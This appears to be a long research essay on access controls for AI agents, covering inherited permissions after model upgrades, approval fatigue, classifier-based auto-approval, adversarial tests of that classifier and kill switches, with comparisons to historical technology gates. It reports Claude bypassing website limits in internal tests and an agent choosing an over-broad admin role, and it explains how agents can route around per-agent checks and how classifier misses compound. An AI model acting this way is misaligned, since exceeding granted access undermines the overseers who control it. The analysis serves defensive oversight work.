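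*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) extends the problem to groups of agents. One agent may be unable to open a confidential file but able to approve another agent's request to open it. Or one agent may write to a shared document that another reads and acts on. Reviewing each agent's permissions separately would not reveal the problem in either case.

Parisel's method looks for such links and measures how far they reach across an organisation. Think of the company as a tree, with departments branching from the top and files and systems branching from each department. The distance between two actions is

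distance = sensitivity × 2^(−(2*D* + 1)),

where *D* is the depth of the lowest branch that contains both, counting the top of the tree as zero, and sensitivity runs from 1 to 2. Suppose a customer-support agent can write to a queue of support tickets, and a second agent can read both the queue and the payroll records in the finance department. The queue and the payroll records share only the top of the tree, so *D* is 0. With the highest sensitivity, the distance is 2 × ½ = 1. If the second agent could read only the support department's files, *D* would be 1 and the distance at most 2 × ⅛ = 0.25. A company that set its alarm at 0.5 would flag only the first pair.

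The alarm shows only that one agent could influence another across a sensitive boundary. Parisel also assumes that any two agents that can exchange messages can influence each other in both directions, since even an agent that only takes orders sends back results. Under these cautious assumptions, the method could flag a large share of the agents in a company where many of them communicate. Parisel illustrates it with an example company and does not test it on a real one. But the underlying argument still limits Noyan's claim, because an agent that never receives the payroll credential can reach the payroll records through an agent that has one.

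### A new model with old permissions

The safety of a set of permissions also depends on what the model can do with them. Suppose a company lets an agent read its source code and run programs so that it can fix small bugs. A weak model may be unable to do much more than that, but a stronger one might use the same permissions to find a serious flaw and write a program that exploits it. If the company replaces the weak model with the stronger one, the agent keeps its name, account and tokens, so every check has the same result as before.

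An agent's permissions can fail as an early gate after a model upgrade, even if the person who set them judged the old model correctly and the gate still works as designed. The old model's lack of ability provided part of the protection, and the upgrade removed that part.

The effect grows with the time between reviews. METR estimates that time horizons double every 3.6 months, or slightly more than three times a year. If a company reviews its agents' permissions annually and always uses the latest model, the model in use just before a review could complete tasks about ten times as long as the model assessed at the previous review could.

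*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes tying an agent's authority to the evidence that justified it. The owner sets a limit that the agent can never exceed. Within that limit, the agent's actual authority depends on evidence that is both valid and applicable. The distinction between valid and applicable matters when a model is upgraded, because a test result can still be true of the old model but not apply to the new one.

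Consider the firm from the first section, and suppose it has let an agent make payments of up to 500 dollars after testing it on a large set of invoices, some with hidden instructions. The firm then switches to a new model. Under Shajari's proposal, the steps would be roughly these:

1. The system records that the model has changed and looks up which evidence depended on it.
2. The invoice tests no longer apply, so the claim that the agent ignores hidden instructions loses its support.
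3. The agent's authority shrinks, perhaps to drafting payments that a person must approve. The 500-dollar ceiling stays where it was.
4. The authority's version number, which Shajari calls an epoch, rises by one. If the old model's approved payments are still waiting in a queue, the gate rejects them because they carry the old number.
5. The firm tests the new model. If it passes, the agent gets its payment limit back.

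The same mechanism can respond to changes outside the agent. Shajari's main example is a trading agent whose owners tested it in calm markets. If prices become volatile, the tests no longer apply, and the agent might lose the right to trade without approval even though its model, tools and credentials have not changed.

Shajari built a version for a simulated trading system and checked that authority shrank and recovered as intended and that the system blocked outdated orders. The results show that the bookkeeping can work, but they do not show that the method prevents harm, and Shajari does not claim that they do.

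The hardest part is deciding what evidence to require for a stronger model. Repeating the invoice tests will show whether the new model resists the tricks the firm already knew about, but not whether it can do something with its permissions that the old model couldn't, because nobody wrote a test for that. So after a large jump in ability, the firm should review the permissions as well as rerun the tests.

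If a company with 500 agents spends one working day reviewing each agent after every model upgrade, four upgrades a year will require 2,000 working days, or about eight full-time employees. The company will be tempted to declare most upgrades minor. It may also miss some changes, because developers of hosted models can update them without asking customers. Noyan raises this problem for both the agent and the gate. When a hosted model chooses the permissions, an update can change how strict the gate is without the company's knowledge. Noyan's small classifier avoids this because the company stores a fixed copy of it.

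### Permissions that expire

A simpler protection is to make permissions temporary. In Parkinson and colleagues' scheme, an agent permanently holds only a small baseline of permissions. It can request more, within limits its owner has set, but each addition expires after a fixed time. A new model would then inherit the baseline and at most a few additions that were about to expire, instead of everything the old model had accumulated.

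Each lease would use part of the agent's budget, which refills over time. More powerful permissions would use more. One suggested scale gives reading a weight of 1, writing 3 and administration 9. A multiplier also increases the amount deducted as the session approaches a forbidden combination. For the lethal trifecta, the multiplier is 1.5 when the session has one of the three elements and 3 when it has two, and the system refuses the third no matter how much budget remains. The agent would see these amounts while planning, so it could choose a route that uses less of its budget or give back a permission it no longer needed.

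The researchers acknowledge that agents have no natural reason to save a budget, and they have not yet tested whether models would respond to the prices. But the limits don't depend on the agent being thrifty, because a separate program issues the leases and stops when the budget runs out. This limits how much extra authority a hijacked agent can hold in a given period, though that may be enough for one harmful action. The owner still has to set the baseline, and leases don't help if it is too broad for the next model.

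### What the standards can express

Until recently, the people who wrote access standards didn't need to consider which model was using a token. OAuth can record who granted a permission, which service it is for and when it expires, but its scopes are often too coarse to describe a particular task. Surapani and colleagues describe two extensions that help. Rich Authorization Requests lets a token carry details of a particular transaction, and token exchange lets one service act on behalf of a user at another service. Neither extension turns a loosely worded request into an exact list of permitted actions.

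The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting agents to tools, has spread quickly. A study that Surapani and colleagues cite found 177,436 tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public MCP repositories, and a growing share of them could take actions. Surveys of agent communication protocols still rate the protocols' handling of security and identity as immature.

A draft specification, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, would treat each agent as software with delegated authority and preserve information about the user it acts for. Surapani and colleagues want an agent's official record to go further and include its model, tools, owner and right to create sub-agents. They say a change of model should trigger a review or withdrawal of the agent's credentials, and a new tool should require new approval. If services could see that record, they could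 refuse a token issued for a different model.

Sub-agents need tokens whose permissions they can't expand. One design, the macaroon, lets whoever holds a token add restrictions before passing it on. An agent could add "this repository only" and "expires in ten minutes" to its own token and give the result to a sub-agent. The restrictions work only if the service that receives the token can interpret them, so agents and services need a shared vocabulary that doesn't yet exist.

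Where the check happens also matters. A gate close to the model can use the user's request and the steps that led to a call, but an agent may find a way around it. A gate at the service that holds the data is harder to avoid, but it may receive only a valid token. Amazon, Google and Microsoft already let customers restrict what an agent may do in their clouds. Surapani and colleagues write that these controls do not give the service a way to identify which task or user justifies a particular call. They recommend several checks in sequence, with a person's approval for payments, deletions and other serious actions.

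### Approval by habit

Asking a person for approval works only if the person reads the request. The best evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which long asked users by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* cites Anthropic research in which users approved 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%.

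A high approval rate is consistent with careful review. If only one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. Comparing two kinds of request within the same product is more informative. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval but only 3% of requests to carry out a single action, so people do push back when they have something substantial to consider. But a plan is also more likely than a command to differ from what the user wants, so some of the gap would exist even if users read everything.

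In an Anthropic experiment, a research company recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what was being tested. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. An automatic classifier blocked the same commands in 937 cases, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

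The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked only six that the classifier allowed. Requiring a tired tester's approval as well as the classifier's would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, and 110 would still have got through.

The testers worked in a practice environment with no code or data of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than a programmer at work. Anthropic also sells the product, so it had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. But the gap is very large for these factors to explain, and the decline during a session is what one would expect if people had stopped reading.

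Other figures suggest that many users had already stopped approving actions one by one. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off. According to Resilient Cyber, users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and the share rose above 40% by their 750th session.

By June 2026, almost half of the people using Claude Code from the command line had written a standing rule to approve certain commands. Many of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python, which lets the agent do nearly anything. The rules also make inherited permissions worse because they name a command and not a model. If a user impatiently approved a command for a weak model, that approval also covers the model's successors.

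Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users let the agent work for longer without approving each step but interrupted it more often when something looked wrong. This kind of monitoring may be a better use of their attention, but it helps only when they notice a problem in time and can undo the damage.

Sandboxing keeps people from approving actions out of habit, because nobody has to approve anything inside the sandbox. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but demanding to maintain, since someone has to configure each new capability. An agent also has to leave the sandbox to send a file or update a website.

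### Letting a classifier hold the gate

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made automatic checking the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. A classifier examines each tool call and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. Users can still choose manual approval, and company administrators can turn the automatic mode off. Anthropic announced in October that most of its other apps would get the same default.

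The mode has some features of a well-designed gate. The check happens before the action, outside the model that proposed it. The classifier should never approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address. The software also ignores the broad Python rules while the mode is on, since they would let commands skip the check. In one case inside Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. The classifier detected the mismatch and blocked the action.

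But the classifier is also a model, and it missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. If an agent tried three different harmful actions, and each had an independent 11% chance of passing, at least one would get through about 30% of the time. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system returns to manual approval. The person approving may be more alert after a series of blocks, or may just want the task finished.

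Outside tests of the classifier had mixed results. Apollo Research, a British AI safety firm, attacked it with artificial examples meant to expose its weaknesses. Anthropic's improvements reduced the share of these examples that the classifier missed from 12% to 7%. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, tried to hijack agents by hiding instructions in web pages and other content. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models with the classifier on, compared with 5.83% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a similar feature. However, only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's models with permission checks off and no additional safeguards. Almost all of the protection in that test came from the models' own resistance, so the result is weak evidence of how well the classifier would control a model that was itself trying to do harm.

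Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic checking. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users choose their own mode, and those who choose manual approval may do riskier work. Together, these results support using a classifier instead of manual approval for routine actions, but not for the most serious decisions. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

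### Cutting the connection

AI developers also have to limit the agents they run internally. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had submitted forms on real websites and worked around site restrictions during tests and internal use. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company then suspended live web access for its internal evaluations.

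OpenAI made a similar change to training. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes keeping models in sandboxes during research and monitoring them closely once employees begin to use them. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), models are trained without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

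Removing the connection applies Noyan's principle to a whole network. Nobody has to judge each request or predict how a stronger model might misuse a website, so it is a good default for a model whose abilities are still unknown, provided the isolation works. The automatic stop is a sensible precaution in case it doesn't.

OpenAI has also built a central switch for its research systems. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the switch covers every research job in which a model produces output and can halt that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The switch is fail-closed, so model output also stops if the switch itself fails.

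The 35 seconds begin when someone, or an automatic monitor, decides to act. An agent that makes one tool call a second could make 35 more calls after that decision, and if the problem took ten minutes to notice, the agent would already have made 600. The switch can limit a long-running problem, such as an agent copying a large database, but it is too slow to prevent a single harmful message, so the company has to rely on the missing connection to prevent that.

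Customers usually can't copy this arrangement, because they buy agents to send emails, update websites and search for current information. Tests without live internet access also reveal less about how a model will behave once it has that access, because a developer's imitation websites won't contain every odd form, broken page and hostile message that an agent will meet on real ones. The model may therefore get its first real internet access from employees or customers, with permissions they chose for the previous model.

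## What happened to gates built early into other technologies?

AI gates are too recent to show how long such controls last, but some gates on older technologies are decades old. The six cases here differ in whether the gate was in place before the capability had spread, who controlled it, whether users wanted it, what substitutes they had, and whether anyone could update it.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

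A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. By 1960, before PALs were introduced, the United States had placed nuclear weapons at allied bases in Europe, including some on aircraft with foreign pilots. At one airfield, a visiting team found a loaded plane ready for take-off with a single young American sentry beside it.

Members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured such bases in December 1960, with the Los Alamos physicist Harold Agnew as their adviser. According to *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001), Sandia, the laboratory that engineered the locks, had recently briefed Agnew on a switch that closed only when it received a particular series of electrical pulses. Its inventor, Donald Wilkes, had meant it to prevent accidents. Agnew realised that it could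 also stop an ally from using a weapon without American consent.

Because the main component already existed, Sandia had the first lock kits ready for Air Force units about seven months after the funding came through. On 6 June 1962, President John F. Kennedy ordered locks for every nuclear weapon in NATO commands or on its way there, whether American or allied forces would use it (The White House, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO*, 1962). According to the National Security Archive, Kennedy had also stopped sending weapons to the European allies until plans for the locks were under way. The pause kept the number of weapons without locks from growing there while the engineers worked.

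The armed forces, who would have to use the locks, did not want them. Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, reports that they feared the locks would make weapons less reliable and resented the suggestion that they could not be trusted. Bellovin (2025), in *When your security is too secure*, adds that senior generals considered Kennedy too young, inexperienced and liberal, and took the order as an insult, although the order's main purpose was to guard against allies and invading troops. The services had the name changed from "Prescribed Action Link" to "Permissive Action Link", which Stevens describes as a subtle but critical change. The generals accepted the locks when they saw that they could move locked weapons closer to the front, since Soviet troops who captured one could not use it.

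Like anyone building an early gate, the engineers had no specification to design against, because nobody had defined the threats or what would count as an adequate response. Sandia therefore assigned people to attack its own designs. A prototype survived about two weeks of attempts at a National Security Agency facility, and then a Sandia engineer found a weakness that those attempts had missed. The lock also needed procedures and maintenance, so two of its developers went to Europe to help officers work out how to store the codes and release them on the president's order, and two others followed to fix unreliable batteries.

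Deploying PALs took much longer than developing them. In 1974, twelve years after Kennedy's order, some American weapons in Greece or Turkey still had no PAL, according to Bellovin. In 1981, half of the PALs in use were still mechanical combination locks.

### The code of eight zeros

Kennedy's order did not cover the Minuteman missiles in silos in the United States. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) postponed a decision on them until a feasibility report was ready. The missiles did get a coded panel, which had to send an "enable" signal before they would accept a launch command. Robert McNamara, then defence secretary, believed he had personally made sure the locks were installed.

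Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, later told McNamara that the code had been eight zeros and that every crew knew it. In Blair's account, quoted in *How likely is a failure of nuclear deterrence*, McNamara replied, "I am shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged." But the military told Congress that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

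Blair (2015) responded by citing documents. A technical manual in force in June 1973 states that the panel's code switches will normally be set at 00000000. The launch checklist includes a step for turning the enable switch but none for entering a code. The first checklist with a code-entry step appears in a manual dated March 1978, after the Strategic Air Command had replaced the panels.

Blair's evidence is much more detailed than the denial, but where the code was kept matters more than its exact digits. The command's history for 1977, which Blair quotes, describes "removing the launch enable code" from the launch control centres. If the crews had the code in the room until then, it could not have stopped them from launching, whatever it was. The missiles nominally had a lock for up to 15 years, and the official responsible for it thought it worked, but the people operating it had in effect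 left it open.

The reason for the 1977 change was partly financial. The command wanted fewer launch officers, which meant more frequent shifts, and it proposed to let one of the two officers on duty sleep. That weakened the rule that two people must always watch each other, so the command needed a technical control to make up for it. As with the weapons in Europe, the military accepted a stricter lock when the lock let it do something it wanted.

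The controls on nuclear weapons are still in place. Missile, submarine and bomber crews all need a code from outside before they can use their weapons, according to the *Nuclear Matters Handbook 2020* (2020), a US Defense Department guide, although not every weapon has every type of control. F.E. Warren Air Force Base's *The myth of the big red button* names the National Security Agency and US Strategic Command as the suppliers of the Minuteman codes. Crews change those codes every year, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Minot Airmen Update ICBM Launch Codes* reports that the work at a launch site can take up to 20 hours. Because crews make these changes in person, the codes are unlikely to return to all zeros unnoticed.

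It is hard to say how much PALs have contributed to safety. Nobody has set off an American nuclear weapon without authority, but the weapons also had guards, fences and the two-person rule. The Soviet Union relied mainly on human controls and declined PAL technology when the United States offered it in 1971, preferring, in a phrase Bellovin quotes, "people watching people who watched still other people".

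### Speed limits in GPS receivers

A satellite navigation receiver built for an aircraft could also help guide a missile. Many civilian receivers therefore stop working when they move too fast or climb too high. Raveon's *COCOM GPS Tracking Limits* describes one made by Trimble that stops giving positions above 1,000 knots (about 514 metres a second) or 18,000 metres, and keeps resetting until it is back within both limits. COCOM was a Cold War export-control body that closed in 1994.

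Manufacturers, not the government, install these limits. *U.S. Export Controls on GPS/GNSS Equipment* (Kim, 2022) describes the American rules, which put civilian airborne receivers that work above 600 metres a second on a list of missile technology. Exporting items on that list requires a Commerce Department licence, with few exceptions. Ordinary commercial receivers are much less restricted, so a manufacturer that wants to sell abroad has a good reason to add a cut-off. The speed threshold comes from the Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among missile-producing countries, so manufacturers in other member states face a similar rule.

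The threshold separates most civilian uses from ballistic missiles well. An airliner cruises at about 250 metres a second. Ignoring air resistance, a missile with a range of 300 km has to reach about √(9.8 × 300,000) ≈ 1,700 metres a second. Few civilian customers need a receiver that works between those speeds, so almost nobody notices the gate.

Satellite builders are an exception and can get permission. In a post to a cryptography mailing list, Adamsc (1996) quoted the small print of a receiver's specification sheet, which listed versions for American buyers that worked at up to 25,000 knots, well above the speed of a satellite in low orbit.

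The altitude limit is less well chosen. A research balloon can drift far above 18,000 metres at wind speed, and a receiver like Trimble's will stop working there even though the balloon threatens no one. The civilian rule that Kim describes has a speed threshold but no altitude threshold, so a manufacturer that keeps the old altitude cut-off enforces a limit that is not in the rule. Changing the rule also does not change receivers already sold.

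Substitutes have also improved. Russia, Europe and China now run their own satellite systems, and companies in many countries make receivers. A government that can build a ballistic missile can probably design a receiver for it. The speed limit doesn't affect drones and cruise missiles that fly no faster than an airliner, though export law separately covers receivers designed for missiles. The gate has lasted for decades, probably because it inconveniences honest users so little. Nobody knows how many missile programmes it has delayed.

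### The Clipper chip

On 16 April 1993, the White House announced a chip, designed by the National Security Agency, that would encrypt telephone calls but let police decrypt them with legal authorisation. The government would keep a copy of each chip's secret key, split between two agencies so that neither could use it alone. Police with permission to tap a call would need to obtain both halves.

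The split key was a fairly careful gate on the police, but the programme's larger purpose was to ensure that strong encryption reached the public only in a form the government could open. The programme came in time to influence telephones. AT&T was about to sell an encrypting telephone that used a different method, and switched to Clipper at the government's request. But it came too late for computers, because the programmer Phil Zimmermann had published PGP, a free program for encrypting email, in 1991.

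Buyers had little reason to choose Clipper because they could get strong encryption elsewhere without giving the US government a copy of the key. Foreign customers had even more reason to buy elsewhere. The government also kept the encryption method secret, so independent experts could not check it. Clipper became a federal standard in February 1994, but the standard was voluntary, so a criminal who expected a wiretap could buy something else.

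In 1994, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that the chip also had a flaw that let users use its encryption while preventing the police from using the stored key. Because the design was in hardware, the government could not fix the flaw in telephones already sold with a software update.

Few customers outside government bought the telephones. By 1996, officials had moved on to proposals for private companies to hold the keys, and that year a National Research Council committee advised the government not to promote such schemes aggressively. Clipper would probably have failed even without the flaw Blaze discovered, because it depended on people choosing it over alternatives, and the government had neither banned those nor offered anything better.

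### Nvidia's mining limiter

In early 2021, gamers were competing for graphics cards with miners, who earned the cryptocurrency Ethereum by having their cards perform enormous numbers of calculations. On 18 February, Nvidia announced that its forthcoming RTX 3060 card would detect Ethereum mining and cut the mining speed by about half. The company said the limit depended on a secure exchange between the chip, its firmware and the driver, the software through which a computer controls the card.

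The card went on sale on 25 February. Less than three weeks later, Nvidia published a test version of its driver that lifted the limit on some computers. Nvidia said it had accidentally included code meant for internal development. It withdrew the driver but could not recall the copies people had already downloaded. Nvidia had signed and released the software itself, so no attacker had to break anything. A chip licence that relied on the manufacturer's firmware would be open to the same mistake.

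Nvidia tried the limiter again in May 2021, on new versions of the RTX 3060 and three faster cards. Cards it had already sold kept their full mining speed, and miners could also buy cards from its competitor AMD or Nvidia's own mining processors. Gamers generally liked the idea of the limiter, which didn't restrict them.

Miners had a strong incentive to defeat the limit. Suppose, using invented figures, that an unrestricted card earned 6 dollars a day and a restricted one 3 dollars. The owner of 10,000 cards would gain 30,000 dollars a day from removing the limit, and a program that worked on one card would work on all of them. Developers of mining software recovered more and more of the lost speed, and by May 2022 some advertised full performance.

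Ethereum then stopped using mining on 15 September 2022, when it changed how it verified transactions. Nvidia removed the limit in a driver released the following month. The gate had existed for about 20 months, and for the last few it had hardly slowed anyone who wanted to get past it. Ethereum's developers freed cards for gamers by ending mining, a decision that had nothing to do with the limiter.

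### DJI's no-fly zones

DJI, a Chinese company, makes most of the world's consumer drones. In 2013, the year it released its first popular model, it began programming its drones not to fly near major airports. Few people yet owned a drone that was easy to fly. In January 2015, an off-duty government employee crashed a DJI drone on the White House grounds, and within days the company announced an update that would block flights over central Washington.

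Later versions graded the zones by risk. In many zones, pilots with verified accounts could lift the block themselves. To fly at the most sensitive sites, they had to apply to DJI with evidence of permission. The company was therefore deciding who could fly in places where the law already gave that power to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Police officers and firefighters who were entitled to fly sometimes had to wait for DJI to unlock their drones.

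On 13 January 2025, DJI announced that it would stop blocking drone flights in restricted areas of the United States. The FAA had never required the blocks. DJI's app would instead show FAA maps and a warning that the pilot could dismiss. DJI had made a similar change in much of Europe a year earlier. It argued that regulators now hold the operator responsible and have other tools, such as the rule that drones must broadcast their identity.

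Critics, including DJI's former policy head Brendan Schulman, objected to the timing because a small drone had hit a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles four days earlier and put it out of service. Flying in restricted airspace is still illegal, and the warnings may stop pilots who would have strayed into it by mistake. But pilots can dismiss the warnings, so the system is no longer a gate.

DJI's system was easy to update, so the company was able to protect Washington within days. Easy updates also let it remove the block from drones that people already owned. Nobody had defeated the gate on a scale that made it pointless, and no substitute had driven it out of the market. DJI was paying to run the system and receiving the complaints about it, and no law required it to continue.

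### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Laboratories can order custom DNA by post. In 2009, several of the largest companies that make it founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a screening protocol. Members compare each order with a database of sequences from dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. If something looks worrying, an expert reviews the order before the company ships it.

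It is unclear whether this gate was early or late. Scientists announced in 2002, seven years before the protocol, that they had built poliovirus from ordered DNA. But in 2009 synthesis was still expensive, few companies could supply long pieces, and few people could use them.

Each company decides which of its orders to approve, without a central authority. Most customers are researchers with harmless projects, and their orders pass without them noticing the check. Companies are more ambivalent. They do not want to supply an attacker, but screening costs money that a rival outside the consortium can save. As DNA gets cheaper, screening adds proportionally more to the price. For illustration, if screening costs 10 dollars an order, it adds 1% to a 1,000-dollar order and 10% to a 100-dollar order. Customers can also order from companies outside the consortium, or buy a machine that makes DNA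 in their own laboratory.

The US government has encouraged screening without requiring it of everyone, and its policy has been less stable than the companies' own protocol. The Department of Health and Human Services published voluntary guidance in 2010 and expanded it in 2023. In 2024, the White House issued a framework that would require federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen. A May 2025 executive order called for a revised version within 90 days, but the deadline passed without one.

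The consortium has revised the protocol twice, in 2017 and 2024, and companies can update their databases and software without replacing equipment. In October 2025, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues reported in *Science* that screening software had needed updating to recognise some AI-designed sequences.

Screening has lasted 17 years, but it is hard to judge how binding it is. Companies rarely publicise the suspicious orders they turn away, and nobody knows how many people never ordered because they expected a check.

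### The six gates compared

| Gate | Before the capability spread? | Key-holder | Did users want it? | Substitutes | Could it be updated? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PALs | No; added to deployed weapons | The president, through the military command | No at first; later it brought them advantages | None | Yes; new codes and new devices | In use since the early 1960s, but the Minuteman lock did not bind crews until 1977 |
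| GPS limits | Largely | Manufacturers, under export licensing | Few noticed it | Foreign or purpose-built receivers | The rule, yes; receivers already sold, rarely | Still in use |
| Clipper | For telephones, yes; for computers, no | Two government agencies | No | Many, some of them free | No; new chips needed | Abandoned by 1996 |
| Nvidia's limiter | No | Nvidia | Gamers, yes; miners, no | Older and rival cards | Yes | Lifted by mistake in March 2021; removed in October 2022 |
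| DJI's no-fly zones | Largely | DJI | Mixed | Other drones | Yes | Replaced by warnings in the United States in January 2025 |
| DNA screening | Partly | Each supplier | Most hardly noticed it | Suppliers that do not screen; in-house machines | Yes | Still in use, mostly voluntary |

In these cases, how early a gate was built does not predict whether it lasted. Permissive action links (PALs) were added after nuclear weapons already existed and are still in use, while DJI had no-fly zones in its drones almost from the beginning and later dropped them. Starting early may still have helped in some cases. A GPS limit would have been much harder to introduce if millions of unrestricted receivers had already been in use.

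The burden on ordinary users is a better guide. GPS limits and DNA screening hardly affect most customers. The military disliked PALs until the locks allowed it to move weapons forward and let launch officers sleep. Clipper and the mining limiter, by contrast, interfered with what the people they targeted wanted from the product, and those people could choose other products.

The gates that lasted also had someone other than the key-holder with a reason to keep them. Kennedy's order bound the generals, and export law binds receiver manufacturers. Nvidia and DJI were not accountable to anyone for their gates, and each company removed its gate once the gate no longer served its interests. DNA screening fits this pattern less well because it is mostly voluntary, although consortium members have made promises to one another and the government has endorsed the practice.

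An update can maintain or remove a gate, so it matters who controls the updates and whether anyone can object. The Minuteman lock also shows that a gate can stay in place without restricting anyone, and someone counting installed locks in 1970 would have wrongly counted it as a success.

These patterns are suggestive at best. The six cases are well-known examples, not a random sample, and a different six might show different patterns. The table compares them on five features. Even with only two possible values per feature, there would be 32 combinations, so six cases are too few to tell which feature made the outcomes differ.

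Failures are also more likely to be publicised than successes. Blaze's discovery and Nvidia's faulty driver made the news, but a missile programme that gave up on buying receivers would not have. Secrecy may hide occasions when a PAL prevented a disaster, but it can also hide failures, as it hid the state of the Minuteman lock from the defence secretary.

The largest difference from AI is that most of these gates controlled a device whose abilities stayed the same. A bomb built in 1962 was no more powerful in 1977, and a GPS receiver gains no new abilities after it is sold. Engineers could therefore work out what the gate had to stop and then spend years improving it. DNA screening is the most similar to the AI problem because the range of sequences it must recognise keeps growing, and it is the one gate whose operators have had to revise what they look for.
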